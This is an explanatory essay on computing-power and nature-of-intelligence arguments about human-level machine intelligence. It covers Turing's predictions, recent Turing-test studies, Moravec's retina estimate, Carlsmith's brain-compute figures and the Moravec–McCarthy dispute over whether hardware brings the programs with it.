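# Arguments from computing power and from the nature of intelligence about human-level machine intelligence

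## What the two kinds of argument claim

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do the range of intellectual tasks that a typical human can do. Mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued since the first electronic computers of the 1940s about whether and when anyone could build such a machine. Two kinds of argument recur. An argument from computing power rests mainly on a claim about how much computation machines have, how much the task needs, or how much nobody will ever have. An argument from the nature of intelligence starts from a claim about what thought essentially is, and concludes that machines can have it, cannot have it, or lack some part of it. Optimists and sceptics have used both kinds, often in the same essay.

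### Where the bar stands

"Human-level" has meant very different things, and a prediction can come true under one meaning while it stays decades away under another.

The oldest bar for human-level machine intelligence is conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. The figure for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot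 from the 1960s used as a control, was 23%. Jones and Bergen call the 73% result the first time any system has passed the three-player game. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, calls such claims premature. In that study's games, which had no time limit and used the older GPT-4, only one participant mistook the machine for the human, and participants typically needed more than five minutes to decide. Five minutes of chat is plainly a low bar, though the two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the studies used different models as well as different time limits.

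Paid work is a higher bar. For a survey of experts, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wanted a definition that rested on behaviour and avoided the phrase "human-level", which they thought would provoke resistance. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted online in 2025, more than a decade after the survey, defines the bar as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and the two philosophers later wished they had specified "most". *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, uses a narrower bar, the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives AI an even chance of clearing it by 2034. It gives only even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that.

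The highest bar for human-level machine intelligence is the ability to do every human task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why the second is 69 years later, but suspect the wording and order of the questions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round of the survey. The gap remained, with dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian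 news report.

Matching a typical human across intellectual tasks is harder than passing a five-minute chat test and easier than outperforming every worker at every task. Much of the apparent disagreement about when machines will reach human level arises because some authors have one of these other standards in mind.

### Measuring computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP of work. Older writers measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may multiply two numbers, copy a number or jump to another line of the program, so there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s.

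Predictions about future machines usually rely on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Moore's law is an industry trend rather than a law of physics, and it describes only the number of components. Forecasters who use it to predict operations per second or per dollar have to assume that these grow at a similar pace.

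Steady doubling has an effect on dates that explains much of the appeal of the power argument. Suppose machines now perform *C* operations a second, the target is *N*, and the doubling time is *d* years. Then the wait is

wait = *d* × log₂(*N* / *C*).

Closing a millionfold shortfall takes about twenty doublings, or forty years at two years each. If the forecaster has set *N* a thousand times too low, the date is only another twenty years later, so people who disagree widely about the brain can still arrive at fairly similar dates. The forecast is more sensitive to *d*. With a doubling time of three years, the forty-year wait becomes sixty, and if the doubling stops short of the target, the forecast no longer gives a date.

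Hardware limits how many operations a computer can do, but the program determines which ones it does, so a computer as fast as a brain may still do nothing but process payroll. For systems that learn, engineers first *train* a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge stock of examples, and then *run* it to get answers. Training takes a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, while running requires a certain rate, measured in FLOP/s. A second of adult thinking resembles running, and the years of learning behind it resemble training. Thirty years contain almost a billion seconds, so estimates of how much computation a mind needs may differ by a factor of a billion depending on which of the two is meant.

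### The four schemas

The optimistic argument from computing power goes like this:

1. The human brain performs *N* operations a second.
2. Machines will perform *N* operations a second by year *Y*.
3. Once enough computing power exists, the programs needed for human-level intelligence will follow.
4. So human-level machine intelligence will arrive around year *Y*.

Nearly all the published calculations concern the argument's first two premises. The third, the sufficiency premise, contains no number, and without it the argument establishes only when hardware will no longer be the obstacle.

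Sceptics turn the quantity round:

1. Human-level intelligence requires at least *M* operations.
2. Nobody will be able to obtain *M* operations, because of physics, cost or the mathematics of the problem.
3. So nobody will build human-level machine intelligence.

The words "at least" are the hardest part of the claim to defend. It is fairly easy to show that one method of building an intelligent machine would need too much computing power. The conclusion requires this to be true of every method, and the human brain counts against that, because it fits inside a skull and runs on the energy from an ordinary diet.

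From the nature of intelligence, the optimist's argument is shorter and has no calendar in it:

1. Thought is computation.
2. Machines can carry out any computation.
3. So machines can think.

This argument supports only the conclusion that human-level machine intelligence is possible. A reader could accept every line and still expect it to take ten thousand years. The second line also depends on an unstated condition, that the machine has enough memory and time, so computing power still matters.

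The sceptical counterpart has been filled in with a great many different properties, from a soul to a body:

1. Thought requires *X*.
2. Machines lack *X*.
3. So machines cannot think.

The argument that machines cannot think because they lack *X* is not valid as written. If "machines lack *X*" describes only current machines, the most that follows is that they do not think yet. To conclude that machines cannot think, the sceptic must show that no machine could ever acquire *X*, which is a much stronger claim.

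### Turing's paper as a mixture of both

Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as its memory in binary digits, or the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, had about 165,000 digits, and he thought 10^7 practicable with the techniques of the day. Estimates for the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15, and he inclined to the low end. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this capacity and that most of the rest held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9 digits,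 "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9.

Speed worried Turing even less. Parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he took this as a margin of safety. That now seems too optimistic, because he was comparing one component with one cell. A brain has tens of billions of cells working at once, whereas the Manchester machine carried out its instructions one at a time. Later estimates that add up the operations of the whole brain put the required speed much higher.

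Since machines were already fast enough and sufficient storage was on its way, Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was thrown away. That comes to 1,000 digits × 60 people × 365 days × 50 years, or about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, enough to fill the store he had in mind. (He doesn't say whether his daily thousand were decimal or binary digits. If decimal, the team would overshoot about threefold.) The calculation shows that his date was not absurd, but it assumes the fifty years. By the same reasoning, six hundred programmers would need five years and six would need five hundred years.

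He also did not expect anyone to do it that way. He wrote that "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the ones that learned well, a process like evolution but faster. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much effort as teaching a human child. He did not estimate how many child machines one would have to try, and the date depends on that number.

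Turing's case that such a machine is possible at all uses none of these figures. It rests on universality, the mathematical result that one digital computer, given the right program and enough storage and speed, can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning any machine that moves in distinct steps from one definite state to another. Turing conceded that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, so he also needed to assume that a digital computer can come close enough to the brain's behaviour for an interrogator not to notice the difference. He supported this with an analogy. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, might give slightly varying answers when asked for the value of pi. A digital computer could not predict those answers exactly, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable odds, and nobody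 would easily tell the two apart. The argument works for differential analysers, but his opponents dispute whether brains are like them in this respect, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments to offer.

Turing made a cautious version of the argument that thought is computation. He claimed only that computation could reproduce a thinker's outward behaviour, and he dismissed the question of whether the machine would *really* think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

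Turing's fifty-year prediction rests on his estimates of storage, speed and programming labour. His claim that a machine could play the imitation game at all rests on the universality of digital computers and their ability to imitate the brain. The two arguments can therefore fail separately. If the game turned out to need 10^15 binary digits of storage, he would have to change the date, but success would still be possible. If some part of human conversation were beyond any digital computer, the prediction would fail no matter how much storage was available.

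Turing also answered the sceptics' arguments from the nature of intelligence, including one from mathematical logic, and in places he did so by turning them into arguments about computing power. Sceptics said that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had met, which were ugly, single-purpose and very short of memory. To complain that machines lack diversity of behaviour, he wrote, was just to say that they cannot have much storage capacity. If he was right, engineers could overcome that particular limitation by adding storage. He knew that this answer didn't work for every complaint, because he thought many of them were really about consciousness, and more storage does not obviously help with that.

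Turing's friend the logician Robin Gandy said that Turing had meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda", a remark that Jack Copeland quotes in introducing a reprint of the essay. The prediction is still precise enough to check. A store of 10^9 binary digits is 125 megabytes, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer had a disk many times that size. But Jones and Bergen report that none of the many earlier attempts over the decades had produced a machine that passed. In their own five-minute games, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona picked the human correctly 27% of the time, far under Turing's ceiling of 70%, so his prediction was about twenty-five years early.

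Turing probably underestimated the storage needed too. In the same experiment, interrogators could not reliably tell Meta's Llama-3.1-405B from a person when it had a persona. The model has 405 billion internal numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits, some 6,500 times the amount he predicted. That total is within the range he quoted for the whole brain, but well above the low end, which he preferred. A smaller model might have done as well, however.

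## How much computing power the brain is thought to have

Turing estimated the brain's capacity mainly by its storage. Later writers have mostly tried to estimate its speed, because the optimistic argument from computing power requires a value for *N*, the number of operations the brain performs each second. Researchers cannot measure this number directly, since neurons do not execute instructions or multiply floating-point numbers. They can only estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what the brain does, and the estimate depends heavily on what the computer must reproduce. Published figures range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations a second.

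### Moravec's retina

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) started from the part of the nervous system that handles the early stages of vision, picking out edges and movement in an image. Engineers already knew how to write robot-vision programs that do something similar. The time such a program takes to run gives a rough estimate of the computing power of a given amount of nerve tissue.

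Moravec compared the brain's visual system with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used at the time. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. He assumed that the visual part of the brain is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to the whole image, which allows a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, so the visual system performs 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points. A tightly hand-coded program on the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 × 256 points, about a sixteenth of a million, so a million points would take 160 seconds. By this estimate, the visual system was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast as the PDP-10.

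He then cut the gap tenfold, arguing that a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, but he gave no measurement to support the cut. He rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. The figure of a thousand layers also rests on his assumption that the deeper visual tissue computes as intensively as the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye.

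Two decades later Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, priced the retina alone and scaled up from there to the whole brain. A million fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one of these, so the retina's work comes to

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second,

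or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the total is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. The price of vision had hardly changed since 1976. A PDP-10 ran roughly a million instructions a second, so ten seconds for 256 × 256 points works out at about 150 instructions a point.

Moravec offered two checks on the total. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if it were one three-thousandth, the same reasoning would give an estimate a hundred times higher. The second check compared the brain's memory with its speed. Neurons pass signals to one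 another at junctions called synapses, and at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes. That fits the usual ratio in computers of about one megabyte per MIPS. Moravec acknowledged, however, that video processors have many more MIPS per megabyte and data libraries far fewer, so the match is weak evidence at best.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is much less certain than the arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020) examined the options in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy for which he consulted more than thirty experts. He compared Moravec's retina figure with two neural networks built by other researchers to predict the retina's output signals, one for salamanders and one for primates. He roughly estimated that the networks need 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s for each output cell. A human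 retina has about a million such cells, so the total is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's 10^9. The resulting estimates for the whole brain depend on which measure is used to scale up from the retina.

| Scaling up by | Factor | Brain total from Moravec's retina | Brain total from the neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |
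| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by mass and volume rather than neuron count, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, a brain emulation researcher, objected that the two tissues differ too much for a comparison by volume to be meaningful, and used neuron counts instead. That change alone lowers Moravec's total by a factor of ten to a hundred.

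Moravec probably underestimated the computing power needed to match the retina, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object is going, adapts to different levels of light and responds when an expected flash fails to come. The estimates based on neural networks may well be too high. Those networks predict the firing of individual cells, which an artificial eye might not need to reproduce, and nobody has shown that the job requires networks that large. Although the retina is one of the best understood pieces of nerve tissue, estimates of the computing power needed to match it still span eight orders of magnitude.

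### Counting events at synapses

Most published estimates count the signals passed between neurons. A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fibre. When the spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. A program can represent this change as one addition. The estimate, in operations per second, is the number of synapses, times the average number of spikes each receives per second, times the operations per spike.

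Carlsmith puts most weight on this method. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, so the range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure of 100 FLOP would cover a model that uses 40 FLOP to simulate how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and several simple models of how synapses change with learning.

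A program must also work out when each neuron fires. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure per neuron is enough to recalculate the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, ten thousand times a second. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this more detail than necessary. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells. He judges these too slow, too imprecise or too rare to raise the total much, though he acknowledges that he is relying on what the field emphasises.

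Older estimates by this method were higher. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get about 10^17 operations a second. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10^16. Nearly all of the difference from Carlsmith's lower figures comes from the assumed firing rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At one spike a second, Bostrom's estimate falls to 2.5 × 10^15 and Kurzweil's to 10^14. An error in the method would make all of these estimates wrong, so several of them are hardly better evidence than one.

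The method assumes that a synapse needs no computation while it waits for a spike. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically a thousand times a second. On that basis the estimate starts at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before any allowance for complications. Carlsmith regards the wasted computation as an engineering problem rather than something thinking requires, which seems right. But an engineer who uses existing simulation software would still need enough computing power for those updates.

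### Estimates from programs, energy and wiring

Moravec's approach of pricing one region by a program that does its job works for other regions as well. EfficientNet-B2, a compact image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP to label a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, a pace that would cost the classifier 10^10 FLOP/s. To get from there to a brain, Carlsmith needs to know what share of the brain does comparable work, and how much more computation the classifier would need before it was really as good as a person. His middle guesses are 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and a factor of 100. With the larger share the sum is

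10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s,

and with the smaller share it is 10^16. Other guesses stretch the range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The engineer Eric Drexler did the same kind of sum with programs for speech recognition and translation, and his figures imply totals of only 10^12 and 10^13.

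Physics puts an upper limit on how much computing the brain's energy supply could support. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If each FLOP erased eight bits, an ideal computer on the brain's energy supply could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. With the multiplier circuits that engineers actually build, it could perform about 10^19 FLOP/s.

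This ceiling is not guaranteed to hold, because a machine can in principle compute almost without erasing anything, and the brain may do nothing that resembles a FLOP. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that a computer could match the brain with far fewer FLOP/s than the number of bit erasures per second that the brain's energy supply allows. He largely defers to them, but notes that their best arguments are about the brain's hardware in general and hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

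The brain's wiring offers another way to estimate its computing power, because processors sit idle when data cannot reach them fast enough. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a shorter companion piece, describes two such estimates. The researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain's capacity for moving information with that of Nvidia's V100, a chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and found the brain similar or slightly worse, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts estimated that the brain can traverse 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links between neurons per second. Eight top supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could traverse per second, and the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate. The ratio reflects how people balance supercomputers, and there is no strong reason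 for brains to share it.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are one careful outsider's judgment, and he reports no consensus among the experts. They also concern how much computing power would be enough, and studying the brain reveals little about the minimum. A better-designed program could match the brain with much less.

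### Whether one neuron is itself a network

A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches extending from the cell body. Simple models only add these inputs together, but real dendrites can do more, including firing their own spikes. If that activity matters, an estimate based on counting synaptic events could be far too low. In 2015 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s, allowing for possible computations in dendrites and elsewhere in the cell.

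David Beniaguev and colleagues supplied more concrete evidence in a study released in 2020 and published in 2021. They took a detailed computer model of one type of neuron from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to reproduce its output to the millisecond. This took a network seven layers deep, but when they removed the effect of one type of receptor, NMDA, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about two million times his central figure for the brain.

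Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could do the same job. They also tested their network on exact spike times and voltages, and the brain may not need that precision. An earlier team had used a network of only two layers to reproduce 94% of the variation in a detailed model of a similar cell. Also, a system that takes a lot of computing power to predict need not do an equivalent amount of useful work. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane cannot do the work of a supercomputer. The figure of 2 × 10^21 is also in tension with the energy ceiling, since it is about twice the number of eight-digit FLOP that an ideal computer could perform on 20 watts.

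Dario Amodei, who then advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and calculating the strength of its response takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and calculates its own response before passing the result on, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites divide like a tree, a neuron cannot have more points where a response is calculated than it has inputs, so the computation can rise at most about elevenfold.

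The elevenfold limit holds for a program that updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts only the computation triggered by spikes, which are rare. If a program had to recalculate each dendritic branch every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, a hundred or a thousand branches could multiply his total by a hundred or a thousand. He says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when neurons fire. A good test, proposed by Beniaguev and colleagues, is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a great deal of computation.

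### Copying the tissue and matching the task

Very high estimates of the brain's computing power usually come from people who want to simulate its tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into software, estimates the computing power needed at each level of detail. A model that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that simulates individual spiking neurons needs 10^18. Simulating the brain's metabolism would take 10^25, the states of its protein complexes 10^27, and the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants thought the necessary level lay between spiking neurons and metabolism, though they were not a random sample.

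Human-level machine intelligence doesn't require copying a brain, so most of this detail may be irrelevant. An engineer who had never seen a computer chip might try to estimate its power by counting parts. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which switch up to a billion times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, the engineer would conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its real capacity. People who estimate the brain's computing power by counting synapses could be making the same mistake. Moravec had already based his estimate on efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together, rather than on simulating each neuron. His total allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one.

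Writing such programs requires knowing what the assemblies do. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the living worm across a wide range of conditions. A lack of computing power does not seem to be the obstacle. When engineers don't know what a circuit does, they have to imitate its parts, and the higher estimates become relevant again.

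### The case for 10^14, and the problem of memory

Some AI researchers think that even 10^15 FLOP/s is too much. They use the lower count of 10^14 synapses and assume at most one spike a second and one operation per spike, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. They consider this a generous upper limit because a program doesn't have to simulate every neuron. The cortex groups neurons into tightly connected minicolumns of roughly a hundred, and a program could perform each minicolumn's function directly. They also compare the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They roughly guess that the brain's language areas use about ten times as much computation in a third of a second as GPT-3 does in two passes over a text, for a vaguely similar amount of useful thinking. If so, the brain does no more useful thinking per operation than existing software. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card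 for video games, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so a single card would almost meet the 10^14 estimate.

Critics of the 10^14 figure reply that the card only reaches this speed on dense blocks of numbers, whereas each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others. If a brain-like network were stored in dense blocks, most of the entries would be zeros and the card would have to update them all, which by one estimate raises the computing power required to 10^17 FLOP/s. Data transfer also limits the card. If each event needs a separate one-byte connection strength from memory, 10^14 events a second require 10^14 bytes a second. The card can move about 10^12, so the task would take about a hundred cards.

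Storage may be a bigger problem. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses fill 100 terabytes. The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the connections would take 1,250 chips. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warns that his figures therefore cannot be used to tell which actual computers would match a brain. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every step.

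Defenders of the 10^14 figure answer that the number of synapses overstates what the brain stores, perhaps by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so the brain may need many copies of the same information to use it in many calculations at once, whereas a chip could keep one copy and read it repeatedly. Critics suspect that the apparent surplus makes the brain efficient, and that assuming a language model already holds everything human-level language requires begs the question. No one has measured how much information a brain contains, so the storage requirement is at least as uncertain as the speed.

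On speed alone, current hardware covers most of the range. Nvidia's H100, no longer its fastest chip, is rated at up to about 4 × 10^15 operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses are precise enough. That is about four times his central estimate, and twenty-five of the chips reach the top of his main range, 10^17. AI companies have already built data centres with 100,000 H100s, which nominally perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second. That is 400 times what Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a brain of spiking neurons, and a fifth of what the deep-network model of the neuron would require. Simulating the brain's metabolism would take 25,000 such data centres.

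## Whether enough computing power brings the programs with it

A data centre that matches the brain's speed still needs the right program. The sufficiency premise is that the program will follow once enough computing power exists. AI researchers have disagreed about this since at least May 1976, when a student at Stanford's AI laboratory argued for a similar claim and the laboratory's director disputed it.

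### "With enough power anything will fly"

The student was Moravec, who compared the visual system with the PDP-10 in an essay on why AI had made so little progress. He blamed the shortage of computing power, and argued mainly from the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Inventors with weak engines found the problem heartbreakingly difficult, but Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", even a shingle. He added that engineers could best work out the finer points of lift and turbulence after they had some clumsy aeroplanes to learn from.

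Moravec also saw animals as evidence that intelligence could be built. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains separately from vertebrates, and an octopus in one of Jacques Cousteau's films worked out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Moravec thought that if evolution had produced intelligence several times by trial and error, engineers should manage it fairly soon.

The analogy with flight is incomplete, because a stronger engine gives a shingle the thrust it lacks, while a faster computer only runs the same program sooner. To complete the argument, Moravec claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, methods that try enormous numbers of possibilities, and lacked only the machines to run them. He also expected faster machines to improve the programs, because researchers could test rival schemes by experiment and use the results to design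 better ones. He thought a million dollars would buy enough power in about ten years.

John McCarthy, the laboratory's director, replied before the end of the month in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Yet he thought the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. He called Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", but conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

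McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers. A slow computer can do what a fast one does if it has enough memory and time. Moravec had assumed that a full analysis of a picture takes about a thousand operations, each of which would take 160 seconds on a PDP-10, so one picture would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

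A modern program shows what each of them got right. EfficientNet-B2, the compact image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP to label a picture. A PDP-10 ran roughly a million instructions a second, so at one instruction per FLOP it would take about 17 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because arithmetic on fractions was slow and the classifier's millions of internal numbers would not fit in the machine's main memory. Still, McCarthy was right that a computer of 1976 could have recognised objects in pictures at a tolerable speed, given a program that nobody had. But engineers get such a program by training it, typically on about 1.3 million labelled pictures, and each picture costs about three times as much in training as in use. One pass through the set takes

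1.3 × 10^6 pictures × 3 × 10^9 FLOP ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP,

which would keep a PDP-10 busy for more than a century, and training requires many passes. The machine could have run the program, but nobody could have used it to find the program.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

Moravec and McCarthy were arguing about three claims. The first is that computing power is *necessary*, so that even the cleverest program could not reach human level on a PDP-10. Moravec leaned towards this view and McCarthy denied it. The second, much bolder claim is that power is *sufficient*, so that ideas researchers already have would produce human-level intelligence on a fast enough machine. The third is that power *speeds up the search* for programs, by letting researchers test more ideas and letting machines do more of the searching. McCarthy came close to accepting this third claim in his concession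 about the shortest path.

The optimistic argument requires computing power to be more than a necessary condition for human-level machine intelligence. If power is only necessary, the year when machines match the brain's computing power is the earliest possible date, and the real date could be centuries later. If power is sufficient, human-level machine intelligence arrives in roughly that year. If power speeds up the search for the right programs, the forecaster also has to know how much searching remains, which nobody has measured.

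### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By 1998 Moravec also argued from history that AI's apparent failure over thirty years was due to a lack of computing power. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machine available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) explains that shrinking budgets cancelled out the falling price of computing. AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the price of these machines could hardly go lower, so the power available to each program began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same years, programs learned to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

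Moravec used chess as his comparison case because computer companies wanted the publicity and consistently lent chess programmers their best machines. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec put Deep Blue's speed at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Over forty years, the number of move sequences that a machine could explore had grown ten-million-fold. But computing power was not quite sufficient even in chess, the most favorable case for it. Moravec also credited "a handful of good ideas", which programmers had picked out by trial and error from a larger number.

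Moravec noticed that extra power also changed the kind of program that worked best. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were handcrafted. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh so many hypotheses that it had too many settings for a programmer to adjust, and a learning procedure did it better. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. A faster machine can therefore take over some of the programmer's work, which gives the sufficiency premise a mechanism that the analogy with flight lacked.

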